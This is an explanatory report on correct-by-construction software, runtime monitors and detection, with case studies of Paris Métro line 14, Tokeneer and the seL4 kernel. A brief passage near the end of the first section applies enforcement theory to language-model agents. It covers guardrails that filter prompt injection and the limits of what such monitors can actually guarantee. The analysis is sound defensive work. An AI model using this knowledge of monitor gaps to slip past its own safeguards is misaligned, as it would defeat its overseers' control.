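# Correct by construction, runtime enforcement and detection: the record in safety-critical software and what carries over to learned policies

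## Building, enforcing and detecting: what each can guarantee

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can kill or injure people or do serious damage. It controls trains, aircraft and radiation doses, and it depends on operating systems, compilers and network code with flaws that attackers can exploit to do harm. Engineers have three broad ways to prevent such harm. They can build the software *correct by construction*, using a proof, a type system or the design itself to rule out a stated class of bad behaviour before the program runs. They can add *runtime enforcement*, a mechanism that checks actions while the program runs and blocks or changes those that break a stated rule. Or they can use *detection*, which classifies events as harmful or harmless from evidence, with some rate of misses and false alarms, and triggers a response when it flags an event as harmful.

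These methods were developed for programs that people wrote line by line. A growing number of systems instead contain a *learned policy*, a function from observations to actions that is produced by training and contains no rules that anyone wrote. The word "policy" has another meaning in computer security, where a *security policy* is a rule that separates a system's acceptable executions from its unacceptable ones.

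### One rule, handled three ways

Suppose a program works with a secret file and has a network connection, and its owner requires that it never send data to the network after reading the file. Each run of the program produces an *execution trace*, the sequence of steps it took, such as "read settings, send, read secret, write log, stop". A *specification* is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. The owner's rule can be specified as a requirement that no trace contain a send at any point after a read of the secret file. Clarkson and Schneider (2009) formalise nearly the same rule this way in *Hyperproperties*.

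A language designer could make the violation impossible to write. The crudest method splits the program in two and gives no send operation to the half that can open the secret file. Information-flow type systems offer finer control. *Run-time Principals in Information-flow Type Systems* describes them as usually labeling data high or low security at compile time, so that the compiler can reject a program in which high-security data could reach a low-security output. This check covers every run of the program, but it also rejects some harmless programs. For example, a program that reads the secret only when a flag is set and sends only when the flag is clear never breaks the owner's rule, but a simple checker that ignores the flag will find a read followed by a send in the program text and reject it. Some caution of this kind is unavoidable, because deciding whether an arbitrary program ever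 reaches its send instruction is a form of the halting problem, which no automatic checker can solve for every program.

A monitor leaves the program unchanged and sits between it and the operating system. It stores one bit, which records whether the program has read the secret, and inspects each step just before it happens. If the bit is set and the next step is a send, the monitor halts the program. The program with the flag now runs without trouble, because the monitor checks only the path this run takes. But a faulty program now fails in service, perhaps halfway through its work, instead of being rejected by the compiler.

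An anomaly detector looks for unusual behaviour without being given the rule. *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 1996) defined "normal" for a Unix program by short-range correlations among its system calls, the requests it makes to the operating system for files, network and other services. In the initial experiments, this definition stayed stable during normal behaviour, and the method caught several common intrusions involving the mail program sendmail and the printing program lpr. A detector of this type might catch the theft of the secret file if the thief's code makes the program behave unusually. It might also miss the theft, because in a program that reads files and sends data all day, a read followed by a send is normal, and a detector that records the kind of call but not the name of the file cannot tell this one apart. A harmless new backup feature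 may trigger a false alarm when it first runs.

The *trusted computing base* of a guarantee is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. For the type system, this is the compiler and the hardware under it. For the monitor, it is the monitor's own code, the hooks that pass it each step, and the configuration that marks which file is secret. The classic conditions for trusting a monitor come from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force. It describes a *reference monitor*, which checks every access that programs make to data, devices and other programs. The monitor's implementation must be tamper-proof, run on every access, and be small enough for analysis and tests to establish that it is correct.

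*Complete mediation* is the requirement that no action reaches its target without passing the check, and most of the difficulty in the example comes from meeting it. Schneider warns in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a program may have several obvious ways to send a message and "others buried deep within the bowels of the target". The definition of "send" has to cover them all. For the owner's purposes, writing to a shared folder that another program uploads every night is also a send, but a monitor that checks only network calls will allow it.

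### What a monitor can enforce if it can only halt

Schneider asked which security policies a monitor can enforce if its only remedy is to stop the program. This class of mechanisms, called Execution Monitoring (EM), includes security kernels, reference monitors and firewalls. An EM mechanism observes the steps of one running program, the target, and terminates it if the next step would break the policy. It has no information about what the target would do later, what it might have done instead, or what it does in other runs. Compilers and theorem provers are not EM mechanisms because they work from the program's text.

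A security policy is deliberately defined broadly, as any predicate on sets of executions. The predicate returns true or false for the set of all executions that a system can produce. Three restrictions follow from the limited information available to the monitor.

1. The monitor judges the current execution alone. The policy must therefore reduce to a test P that each execution passes or fails by itself, and a system satisfies the policy exactly when all its executions pass.
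2. The monitor cannot count on the future. If a partial execution τ fails the test, the target might stop right there, so the monitor cannot let τ stand in the hope that later steps will repair it. Every continuation has to fail as well: if P(τ) is false, then P(τσ) is false for every σ.
3. The monitor must reject after finitely many steps. If an execution σ fails, there is some number i such that the first i steps of σ already fail.

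Policies that meet these conditions are *safety properties*, as Leslie Lamport formally defined them in 1985. A violation of a safety property always shows at a definite point in a single execution, and nothing that happens afterwards can undo it. This leads to the theorem that no EM mechanism can enforce a policy that is not a safety property.

The no-send rule is a safety property, since the offending send marks the exact point of violation. Schneider specifies such rules with a *security automaton*, a machine that takes in the target's steps one at a time and moves between states. This rule needs two states:

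```
    any step but read secret            any step but send
             +----+                          +----+
             |    v                          |    v
start --> [ NOT READ ] --- read secret ---> [ READ ]
```

The automaton starts in NOT READ and moves to READ when the target reads the secret. In READ it accepts every step except a send, for which the diagram has no arrow. The monitor runs this automaton alongside the target and terminates the target if it is about to take a step for which the current state has no arrow.

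The overhead of enforcement depends on how often the automaton needs an input. If every change in the target's memory counts as a step, the monitor has to intervene at each machine instruction, which could be very slow. File reads and network sends already pass control to the operating system through system calls, so a two-state check there adds little overhead. Engineers can also build a long safety policy out of small automata, because several monitors in a row enforce all their rules together. A monitor may always enforce a stricter rule than its owner needs, since forbidding more executions never breaks a safety property. However, stricter rules can also block useful functions, and the strictest rule forbids the program to do anything.

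The converse of the theorem fails because, as Schneider noted, there are safety properties that no monitor can enforce. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) later corrected flaws that had let the class of enforceable policies include some that no execution monitor could enforce. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) gives an exact version. It assumes that the monitor can stop any step and must leave acceptable runs unchanged. Under these assumptions, monitors that can only accept or halt enforce exactly those safety properties for which doing nothing is acceptable and an algorithm can decide whether a given finite trace is acceptable.

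### Two rules out of its reach

"Every request is eventually answered" is a *liveness property*, meaning that any finite trace has some continuation that satisfies the rule. Even if a request has waited for an hour, a day or a year, the answer may come at the next step. The monitor therefore never reaches a point at which the rule justifies a halt, and a halt would not produce an answer anyway. In Schneider's example, an automaton can stop a seller who has taken payment from doing anything other than deliver, but it cannot make the seller deliver, so a seller who does nothing forever still complies.

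The rule "the output does not depend on the secret" fails for a different reason. Whether one execution is acceptable depends on which other executions the system has, so no test on single executions can express the rule. Suppose a program reads a secret bit, which is 0, and prints 0. That trace doesn't reveal a leak, because a program that always prints 0 would produce the same one. The leak appears only when the trace is compared with another run, in which the bit is 1 and the program prints 1. Clarkson and Schneider call properties that involve multiple executions *hyperproperties*. One of their examples is *noninterference*, Goguen and Meseguer's rule that removing all commands issued by high-clearance users must not change what low-clearance users observe. Another is a limit on the mean response time over all runs, where a slow run is acceptable if enough of the others are fast.

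In practice, monitors that guard secrets enforce a stricter safety property in place of the real aim. For example, whoever sets the no-send rule presumably wants to keep the file's contents from leaking, but the monitor blocks everything the program tries to send after reading the file, even a request for the weather forecast.

### Monitors that edit, and steps that no monitor can stop

Many real monitors do more than halt a program. Bauer, Ligatti and Walker (2002), in *More Enforceable Security Policies*, modelled monitors that transform a program's sequence of actions when it departs from the policy. An *edit automaton* can suppress an action the program attempts and insert actions of its own. For the secret-file program, the monitor could drop the forbidden send and let the program continue.

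A monitor that can edit a program's actions can enforce more rules than one that can only halt the program. It suppresses and stores each step while the target continues as if the step had taken effect, then releases the stored steps once they form an acceptable sequence, much as databases handle transactions. Consider the rule that a program which does anything must eventually write an audit record. This is a liveness property, which a halting monitor cannot enforce. An edit automaton can enforce it by holding back every step until the target writes the record. If the target never writes it, nothing becomes visible outside, and a run in which nothing happened satisfies the rule.

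Ligatti and colleagues prove that the method works for *renewal properties*, again provided that doing nothing is acceptable and an algorithm can judge finite traces. Under a renewal property, an infinite run is acceptable exactly when the run so far is acceptable at infinitely many points. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some liveness properties. "The program eventually closes every resource it opens" is not one when there are two or more resources. A program can close each resource in turn but always have another open, so the monitor can never release the actions it is holding back.

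Editing does not help enforce noninterference, because the monitor still observes only one execution. It also requires the monitor to pretend that a step has happened while holding it back, which some steps do not allow. For example, a monitor cannot hold back an e-mail, wait for the reply, check what the target does with the reply and only then decide whether to send the e-mail. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) makes the more basic objection that it remains unclear how, in general, an edit automaton would interact with a running system.

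Their own work drops the assumption that the monitor can stop any step. They separate *controllable* actions, which the monitor can prevent, from those that are *only observable*, such as the tick of a clock. Compare two rules. One forbids any login for three time units after a failure; the other requires a delivery within three time units of each request. Both are safety properties in the standard sense. A monitor enforces the login rule by blocking logins until enough ticks have gone by. The delivery rule breaks at a tick, the fourth one after the request, and no monitor can hold back time. (Schneider had seen this case too, and pointed out that a limit counted in execution steps would be enforceable where a limit in seconds is not.)

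Basin and colleagues therefore give necessary and sufficient conditions for a halting monitor to enforce a policy. The empty trace must be acceptable, an algorithm must be able to decide which finite traces are still compatible with the policy, and every violating trace must have a beginning that ends in a controllable action and that no continuation can repair. If the policy is a finite automaton, a computer can check whether it is enforceable and construct the monitor, though the check can take a lot of computation in the worst case. No algorithm can decide enforceability for pushdown automata, which add an unbounded stack.

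What a monitor can enforce therefore depends on where it sits. At the network interface, it can enforce the no-send rule with only a log of file reads, because the violation happens at a send and the monitor controls sends. At the file system, with only a log of network traffic, it cannot enforce that rule and could only forbid the read, which is a stricter rule and might make the program useless. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) applies the same limits to AI systems, where a safeguard can suppress only events that the system controls and can base its decision only on information that it observes.

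### Proof before execution, error rates, and mixtures

Someone who has the program's text can reason about all its executions at once, and so can prove rules that no monitor can enforce. One can prove that every request gets an answer by showing that some measure of the remaining work keeps shrinking until the answer comes. Proving that the output does not depend on a secret involves comparing two runs that differ only in the secret. Clarkson and Schneider give a proof method for rules about multiple executions when a violation always shows in a fixed number of finite traces, but they had no complete method for the wider classes of such rules. The confidentiality proof for the operating-system kernel seL4 is a working example of reasoning across executions.

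Refinement can also break multi-execution rules. Engineers often verify an abstract design and then prove *refinement*, meaning that a more detailed version does nothing that the abstract one does not allow. This preserves every property of single executions, but it may not preserve a policy that the possible outputs be independent of a secret bit. A design that leaves open whether the system outputs 0, 1 or the secret bit satisfies that policy, because both outputs are possible whatever the secret is. A version that always outputs the secret bit is a legitimate refinement of this design, yet it reveals the secret.

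Hamlen and colleagues found that a monitor with access to the program's text can enforce strictly more policies than static analysis, which has to accept or reject a program before it runs. This is probably because, as with the program with the flag, a monitor can wait to see which path a run takes, and that settles questions that are hard or impossible to settle in advance. A proof written by hand can get past some of these limits on static analysis for one particular program, but someone has to do the work of writing it.

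Detection offers no guarantee comparable to these theorems. Its miss and false-alarm rates come from tests on a particular set of attacks and ordinary use, and they apply to new attacks only to the extent that those resemble the old ones. An attacker who knows the detector has every reason to make the attack look ordinary. But detection can work where nobody has managed to write down the rule, and on events that nobody can prevent.

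Real systems mix the three. Software fault isolation sandboxes a program by rewriting it before it runs so that it carries its own memory checks. This puts enforcement in place by construction, and the rewriting tool becomes part of the trusted computing base. Recent designs for language-model agents, programs in which a language model chooses which software tools to call, mix the approaches more freely, though *VIGIL* (2026) stays close to the classical theory. It expresses rules such as "this action only after that check" as safety properties and turns each decision into one query to a logic solver over the recorded trace. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes an edit automaton for agents that call tools through the Model Context Protocol. The automaton suppresses tool calls above a rate limit and inserts a request for user consent before risky operations.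 It also flags sequences of calls that depart from learned profiles and strips text that looks like *prompt injection*, instructions that an attacker has planted in data for the model to follow.

The rate limit in that design is enforcement in the full sense, because a count either exceeds the threshold or does not. Stripping suspicious text is detection followed by blocking, and however reliable the blocking is, it can be no more accurate than the guess that triggers it. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) observes that recent guardrails for agents each use a fixed policy language and checker and then report empirical violation rates, which are weaker evidence than the word "enforcement" suggests.

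So we learn little from a system's label. It is more useful to ask what the system guaranteed and under which assumptions, what still went wrong, how much the protection cost, and how much it slowed the system or limited its functions.

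## Paris Métro line 14: train control derived by proof

Programmers usually write a program first and look for its errors afterwards. In *A Constructive Approach to the Problem of Program Correctness* (1968), Edsger Dijkstra proposed controlling how a program is written so that it is correct "a priori", with its proof developed alongside it. His example came from parallel programming, and the same approach had already produced a whole multiprogramming system. The phrase "correctness by construction" came into use later. The software firm Praxis named its development process after it, and the Paris transport operator RATP adopted "correct by construction" as its goal for the software of a driverless metro.

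Before line 14, RATP had followed the usual order of writing the software first and checking it afterwards. SACEM, a computer system that let trains run closer together on the RER A suburban line, entered service in 1988. RATP had been unable to tell whether the tests were sufficient, so it had paid for a proof of the finished code. Engineers added conditions to the program that had to hold before and after each part ran, rewrote the specification in mathematics and showed by hand that the two agreed. According to Dollé (2007), an engineer at Siemens, this turned up about twenty design errors and was very expensive. In *B*, a talk on RATP's experience, Pelhate (2001) adds that it delayed the opening by a year.

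For Météor, the project that became line 14, RATP therefore required formal methods from the start. The contractor, Matra Transport International (later part of Siemens), used the B method, invented by Jean-Raymond Abrial. The tools were not ready for a project of this size. Atelier B's *The big picture* (2021) puts the cost of strengthening the prototype at €3 million over five years, which RATP, the French railways and the research institute INRETS shared.

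### From abstract machine to code

A development in B starts with an *abstract machine*, which has variables, operations that change them, and an *invariant*, a statement about the variables that must always be true. Suppose we want no two trains ever to occupy the same block (a section of track). To keep the example small, assume each train occupies exactly one block at a time and moves only when the software allows it.

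```
ABSTRACT MACHINE
  variable     at      (gives the block of each train)
  invariant    if t and u are different trains, at(t) ≠ at(u)
  move(t, b)   if no train u has at(u) = b
               then at(t) := b
               else change nothing
```

The B tool generates *proof obligations*, the logical statements that someone has to prove before the development counts as correct. One obligation is that `move` preserves the invariant that no two trains share a block. If the invariant holds and `move` sends train t to block b, the other trains stay where they were, so no two of them share a block. `move` checked that none of them was in b, so none shares a block with t either. Without that check, the proof would fail because nothing in the machine implies "at(u) ≠ b" for every other train u.

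Searching through all the trains at every request is clumsy. A programmer would rather keep one true-or-false flag per block, and a refinement step introduces it:

```
REFINEMENT
  variables    at, busy    (busy holds one flag per block)
  link         busy(b) is true exactly when some train u has at(u) = b
  move(t, b)   if busy(b) is false then
                 busy(at(t)) := false
                 busy(b) := true
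                 at(t) := b
```

The refinement obligation is that every step of the new version matches a step of the abstract one and leaves the link true. If busy(b) is true, some train is in b, and neither version moves the train. If busy(b) is false, both versions move the train, and we have to check that the flags still match the blocks. Block b now has a train and a true flag. Block a now has a false flag, so we need to show that it is empty. It is, because train t has left and the invariant ruled out a second train there. No other block has changed.

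If the programmer puts `at(t) := b` first, the line that should clear the old block looks up the train's new position and finds b. If that line runs last, it marks b as free while the train is in it, and the software could admit a second train. A test would reveal this only if it sent another train to the same block. In B, the obligation for b reduces to "false = true", so the proof fails.

Dollé gives a small example of his own, in which a train inside a forbidden zone must trigger its emergency brake. In the abstract version, the brake is on exactly when the zone and the stretch of track under the train share a point. The refinement replaces the two sets with the intervals a..b and c..d and compares their ends, which yields eight proof obligations. Dollé leaves one to the reader, for the branch that keeps the brake off when b ≤ c. It can't be proved, because if b = c, the front of the train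 is on the first point of the zone and the brake should be on. The error may or may not be deliberate, and a reader could easily miss it.

Refinement continues until the model uses only constructs that a programming language also has. Tools then translate the final model into Ada. Siemens uses two independently built translators to guard against errors in either.

### What the proof replaced, and what RATP still found

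The safety software of line 14 came to 115,000 lines of B and 86,000 lines of Ada. It generated 27,800 proof obligations, and the team proved all of them. Accounts differ on how many had to be proved by hand. *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, a mailing-list post, gives 8.1%, or about 2,250 proofs, which took 7.1 person-months. *New Ways of Using Formal Models in Industry* (Leuschel, 2021) reports that the tool proved 83% automatically, which would leave about 4,700. The two figures may be counts from different stages.

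Once it had proofs, Matra dropped unit and integration tests and kept only function tests, as Boulanger and Gallardo (2000) describe in *Validation and verification of METEOR safety software*. A unit test checks a piece of code against its detailed design, which the proof already does for every input. Function tests remained necessary because a person translates the written requirements into B and can misread them. Siemens therefore derives its tests from the written requirements and never from the B translation.

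Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues (2020), in *Applying a Formal Method in Industry*, report that no bugs were found after the proof was complete, either in validation and on-site testing or in service since October 1998. They work for ClearSy, the company behind the B tool. Boulanger and Gallardo, however, report that the operator, RATP, found problems in its own checks before the line opened. RATP ran more than 5,000 tests in a simulated environment, in parallel with Matra's validation. It raised 400 safety criticisms of the specifications and found 110 anomalies in the safety-critical software, across three versions of three applications. Matra corrected all the safety-critical anomalies before the final release.

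Both accounts can be true if the anomalies predate the finished proofs or lie outside the proved code, but Boulanger and Gallardo give no breakdown. The claim of "no bugs since opening" is about software that had been through both a proof and a large independent test campaign. The 400 criticisms also matter, because code proved to match a mistaken specification would contain the same mistake.

The track data needed separate checks because Matra kept the program generic and put the layout of the line and the characteristics of the trains into data files. RATP's team ran the data generation backwards to see whether it recovered the original figures, and found a great many errors. *Automated Property Verification for Large Scale B Models with ProB* describes the same dependence in the San Juan metro, where the proved software rested on assumptions about the rail network that needed separate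 validation. Lecomte and colleagues recall that in the early 2000s people usually needed more than six months to check 100,000 items of data against 1,000 rules. Once engineers have written the rules in B's notation, a tool does it in minutes.

### A processor that checks its arithmetic

A proof about source code does not protect against electrical interference that flips a bit in memory, or a compiler that turns correct Ada into wrong machine code. To deal with these faults at run time on line 14, Matra combined B with the *vital coded processor*, a technique that dates from SACEM (Behm, Benoit and colleagues, *Météor*, 1999).

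The processor stores each variable X as a pair of integers. The first, X_F, is the ordinary value, such as a speed. The second is a control part, which Dollé gives as

X_C = −(2^k · X_F mod A) + B_X + D

where A and 2^k are fixed constants, B_X is a signature that depends on the variable and the operations that produced it, and D changes with every computing cycle. If we add 2^k · X_F to X_C and take the result modulo A, the value cancels and B_X + D remains. An analysis tool can therefore work out from the source code, before the train ever runs, which signature each result must carry.

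For the instruction Z = X + Y, the processor adds the two values and, separately, the two control parts, with a correction so that D counts only once. The signature of Z must be B_X + B_Y. If the processor subtracts by mistake, the signature is B_X − B_Y. If it fetches the wrong variable, a wrong signature enters the sum, and if it reads a value left over from the last cycle, D is out of date. A flipped bit in X_F stops the first term from cancelling.

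At the end of each cycle, a separate fail-safe device compares the signatures with the predicted ones. If they differ, it forces every output to its most restrictive setting. This is a *fallback action*, the known safe action that an enforcement mechanism takes when it rejects the proposed one. Railways have a good fallback because a stopped train is usually safe. *RATP safety approach for railway signalling systems* (Chartier, 2007) lists stopping all trains and cutting traction power as the main safety measure.

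So the best-known example of software built by proof also depended on runtime enforcement. Dollé estimates the probability that the check misses an error at around 10⁻¹⁴. Chartier gives a theoretical failure rate of 10⁻¹² per hour for the processor alone and 10⁻⁹ once communication between train and track is included. The check also removes the compiler from the trusted computing base, provided that the compiler and the signature tool do not share a fault. Dollé argues that they do not, because different people built them.

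B covers only uninterrupted sequential code and cannot express real-time limits directly. The coded processor does not remove either restriction. Line 14's designers could reason about time only by assuming that the software runs at constant intervals, which the hardware has to guarantee.

### The line since 1998

Leuschel said in a 2021 talk that the line 14 software was still at version 1.0 and that no issue had been caused by software. By then the line had grown well beyond its original seven stations, and separating the code from the track data probably helped keep the software unchanged. Siemens Mobility (2024) has since replaced the 26-year-old system, so the record of the original software is now complete. The record is good, but it comes mostly from the companies involved and people who work with them, and it would not include a fault that nobody noticed.

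The method spread to other metros. For the Canarsie line in New York, which received its system in 2006, Siemens wrote nearly 270,000 lines of B and proved more than 80,000 obligations. A tool derived three quarters of the detailed model from the abstract one, work that engineers had done by hand for Météor. Alstom's B-based Urbalis 400 equips more than 100 metros, according to Lecomte and colleagues. Both manufacturers reuse their models from one line to the next, so these lines are not independent trials. The European railway software standard EN 50128 recommends formal methods for the most critical functions.

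Pelhate put the cost at about the same as that of conventionally developed software and said the quality was higher. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) cites a European railway study in which the benefits of formal methods were projected to be about five times their cost.

### Tokeneer

A second set of measurements comes from Tokeneer, a much smaller program that controls the door to a secure area with a fingerprint reader. The US National Security Agency commissioned it to find out whether rigorous development was practical, and Praxis built it in 2003. The team wrote the specification in Z, a mathematical notation, and the core of the program in SPARK, a restricted form of Ada. Programmers annotate SPARK code with what each part needs and guarantees, and tools check the code against these annotations. The tools can also prove that the program never triggers a run-time error, such as an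 index outside an array.

The core has 9,939 lines of Ada, and Praxis Critical Systems' *Security by Construction Engineering Software to Exceed EAL5* (2004) lists another 16,564 lines of annotations. The work took 260 person-days, an average of 38 lines of Ada a day over the whole project. Independent testers found no defects in the code and two in the user manual. AdaCore, which sells the SPARK tools, counts four defects since delivery, and another count is five. The rate is therefore about one defect per 2,000 to 2,500 lines.

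The source code became public in 2008. In *A Look at Zero-Defect Code*, Spinellis (2008) found that the code set up its log file names in 17 nearly identical entries, and a programmer would have to edit all of them to change the name. Such repetition makes the code harder to maintain and inflates the count of lines written per day. A low defect count is also easier to achieve in a demonstrator with simulated devices than in a product that customers keep asking to change.

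### How much of the success is due to proof?

Line 14 was a favourable case for proof. The track is fixed, and the software repeats one cycle of computation on integers, true-or-false values and tables. RATP knew what it wanted, had the authority to insist on it and paid for a second validation. Elsewhere, the specification is often the weak point. Abrial writes in *Formal Methods* that industrial requirement documents are usually either almost nonexistent or far too verbose, and that someone generally has to rewrite them before serious modelling can start.

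No version of line 14's software was built without B, so the closest comparison is SACEM, which had the same operator, the same kind of task and an equally fixed track. Proof found about twenty errors in SACEM that remained after conventional development and testing. This suggests that care and a fixed track do not fully explain line 14's record. However, SACEM was also RATP's first safety-critical software and had ambiguous specifications, which may account for some of its errors.

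Lecomte and colleagues describe a project outside the railways that suggests the limits of this method. The project, with the chip maker STMicroelectronics, used Event-B, a relative of B, to derive circuits from a proved specification. The circuits passed the product tests, but the engineers had to specify the target at dozens of levels of detail and revise the model repeatedly. The work took up the time of the company's best practitioners, and the technology never gained users.

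## The seL4 kernel: a machine-checked proof and its record since 2009

Unlike the software of line 14, an operating-system kernel has to serve programs that its designers have never seen, some of them malicious. The kernel is the part of an operating system that runs in the processor's privileged mode. It divides memory and processor time among programs, passes messages between them and controls their access to devices. The processor stops ordinary programs from accessing each other's memory, but it doesn't restrict the kernel in this way. A single faulty line of kernel code can therefore corrupt anything on the machine, and an attacker who takes over the kernel controls all the software that runs on it.

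Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code, and Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, reports about ten critical exploits a year for Linux. A *microkernel* has much less code to get wrong because file systems, network code and device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs. seL4 is a microkernel of roughly 10,000 lines that the Australian research institute NICTA built with the aim of proving it correct. The team completed the proof of the kernel's C code on 29 July 2009. Heiser is one of the kernel's creators, and most of the published figures about it come from people who built or maintain it.

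### Four descriptions of one kernel

The proof links four descriptions of the kernel.

1. The *abstract specification* gives the effect of every system call but not the method. For scheduling, it allows the kernel to pick any thread (a running sequence of instructions) that is ready to run.
2. The *executable specification* fixes the method. It keeps a queue of ready threads for each priority and takes the next thread from the highest queue that is not empty.
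3. The *C code* does the same thing fast. Programmers wrote it by hand from the executable specification.
4. The *binary* is what the compiler makes of the C code and what the processor runs.

The executable specification began as a prototype in the programming language Haskell. Developers could run real programs on it in a simulator, while the proof team imported the same text into Isabelle/HOL, a theorem prover in which people supply the argument and the machine checks every step. The proof also required a precise definition of what the C code does. The team modelled memory as a function from addresses to bytes and avoided some features of C that complicate proofs, such as `goto` and calls through function pointers.

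The 2009 proof stopped at the C code and assumed that the compiler was correct. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes the later extension to the binary. A separate set of tools, including automatic solvers, proves that the compiled kernel behaves as the C proof assumes. Because these tools check the compiler's output, the compiler itself no longer has to be trusted or verified.

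### The simulation condition

Each link in the chain is a refinement proof, as in the B method. Let a be a state of the more abstract kernel and s a state of the more concrete one. Write R(a, s) if the two states match, and s → s′ if the kernel can step from s to s′. The condition is:

```
if    R(a, s)  and  s → s′
then  there is some a′  with  a → a′  and  R(a′, s′)
```

Whenever the states match and the concrete kernel takes a step, the abstract kernel must be able to take a step that leads to a matching state. If the two kernels also start in matching states, the condition applies again after each step, so every run of the concrete kernel has a matching run of the abstract one. Matching states are equal in everything that programs can observe from outside.

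Suppose threads A and B are ready, B has the higher priority and thread C is blocked. The executable kernel switches to B, which the abstract kernel allows because it may switch to either A or B. The proof requires only that the abstract kernel allow every step the executable kernel takes, so the executable kernel need not ever switch to A here. If the executable kernel switched to C, the proof would fail, because the abstract kernel has no such step.

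The team proved the condition between the executable and abstract specifications, and again between the C code and the executable specification. Together, the two results show that the C code refines the abstract specification. The model lets user programs change any memory they can access in any way, so the theorem covers malicious programs as well as buggy ones.

### Invariants

The executable kernel relies on its queues instead of checking whether each thread is ready. If an operation blocked thread C but left it at the head of a queue, the kernel would run it. The proof therefore needs an invariant that the scheduler example leaves out, that every queued thread is ready to run. The team must show that every kernel operation preserves this invariant, including operations unrelated to scheduling, because a stray write through a pointer could damage a queue.

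The team's main account of the proof, *seL4* (2010), mentions about 80 invariants of this kind. Proving them took 80% of the effort in the first refinement, and matching the steps took the other 20%. Some of the invariants also make the kernel faster. Before it reuses a block of memory, the kernel must check that nothing in the system still refers to that block. The invariants on its records let it do this with a quick comparison of pointers instead of a search of the whole system.

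The designers also shaped the kernel to keep the proof manageable. It runs with interrupts mostly switched off, and long operations check for waiting interrupts only at a few chosen points. It never allocates memory for itself while running. A program that wants a new kernel object, such as a thread, has to supply the memory from its own share, so the kernel cannot run out of memory.

### Integrity, confidentiality and availability

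A kernel can follow its specification exactly and still leak secrets, if the specification allows it. After 2009 the team therefore proved security theorems about the specification itself, which carry down to the code:

- *Integrity*: a program cannot change data without authority to do so.
- *Confidentiality*: a program cannot learn information from others without authority.
- *Availability*: a program cannot deny others the resources that the kernel manages.

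In seL4, authority consists of holding capabilities, unforgeable tokens that each name a resource and carry the right to use it.

Confidentiality needed the most care because refinement can break properties that compare multiple executions. The abstract scheduler may run any ready thread, so the theorem has to exclude kernels in which a secret determines which thread runs and another program could observe that choice. The theorem holds between *domains*, which are groups of threads that take turns on a fixed schedule, but not between arbitrary threads.

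Klein and colleagues derive most of the availability guarantee from the other two theorems, since fully isolated programs cannot take each other's resources. Time needs a separate analysis of the binary, which gives an upper bound on how long each system call can take. That analysis covered processors that are now mostly obsolete, and it went out of date when Arm stopped publishing instruction timings. Heiser reports that the group has recently redone it for open-source RISC-V processors.

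All of these theorems hold only if the system's setup meets certain conditions. If a designer gives two supposedly isolated components write access to each other, the kernel will allow the writes. Klein's *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* describes a terminal that connects to a secret or a top-secret network, one at a time, and must not let information pass between them. The routing runs on Linux, whose roughly one million lines of code do not need to be trusted. When the user switches networks, a manager program of about 2,000 lines destroys the old Linux instance, clears the network cards and starts a new instance with access only to the new network.

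The architecture fits in a simple diagram, but the arrangement of kernel objects and capabilities that implements it is far more complicated. The team developed a language, capDL, for specifying which component holds which capability. A startup program then creates that arrangement, and some configurations include a proof that it does so correctly. The manager program still needs its own verification.

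### What is verified in 2026

A proof applies to a *configuration*, a particular combination of processor type and kernel options. The table draws on the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* and later announcements in its *seL4 News*. The entry for the RISC-V binary proof, which the Foundation's list does not include, comes from *The seL4 verification project* by Trustworthy Systems, the research group that created the kernel.

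| Configuration | C code meets specification | Integrity and confidentiality | Binary matches C code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm (Sabre Lite board) | yes | yes | yes |
| 32-bit Arm, hypervisor mode | yes | no | no |
| 64-bit Arm | yes | yes, since 2026 | no |
| 64-bit RISC-V | yes, except the fast path for messages | yes | yes |
| 64-bit x86 | yes, without the fast path | no | no |
| 64-bit RISC-V with processor-time budgets | yes, since 2026 | no | no |
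| Any multicore version | no | no | no |

The time budgets matter for machines that run both critical and less critical tasks. In Heiser's example, a network driver may use only 2 microseconds of every 10, which leaves the rest for a control loop that must meet its deadline.

The restriction in the last row is serious because most modern processors have several cores. The proofs rely on the kernel doing one thing at a time. A proof for a "multikernel" version is in progress. In every configuration, the proofs leave out the startup code and the hardware unit that limits which memory a device can reach. A network card that writes directly to memory can bypass the kernel's protections, so designers must trust the card's driver or rely on unverified code to confine the card.

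The confidentiality theorem also leaves out timing. Two programs that share a processor share its caches, fast memory that holds recently used data. If one program fills a cache, the other's next accesses take longer, and the delay can convey information even though no data has passed between them. *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, 2026) describes the remedy, called *time protection*. The kernel gives each domain its own part of the large caches, clears the small ones when it switches domains, and waits until a fixed time so that the time spent clearing reveals nothing. Time protection depends on the hardware providing a way to clear its internal state. Another paper by Sison (2026) recounts earlier tests which found that x86 and Arm processors had no way to clear some of this state, so some timing channels could not be closed. Work to add time protection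 to the seL4 proofs continues.

### Size and cost

In 2009 seL4 had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*. The proof covered 7,500 lines of the C, but not the assembly code or 1,200 lines of startup code. It was 200,000 lines of Isabelle text long, more than 25 for each verified line of C. With new features and theorems, the proof grew to 480,000 lines by 2014 and is now well over a million.

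Published figures for the effort range from 11 to 25 person-years, mainly because they count different things.

| Person-years | What the figure includes | Given by |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | Proof work specific to seL4 | *seL4* (2010), Heiser |
| about 12 | Verification of the kernel itself | Klein |
| about 20 | The 11 above plus 9 on tools, libraries and language models | *seL4* (2010) |
| about 25 | Everything, including design and code | Trustworthy Systems |
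| about 25 | Everything, including exploratory work and models that were never used | Klein |

Design, documentation and coding took about 2.5 person-years and the proof took 20, for a total of about 22.5. The exploratory work probably accounts for most of the remaining difference.

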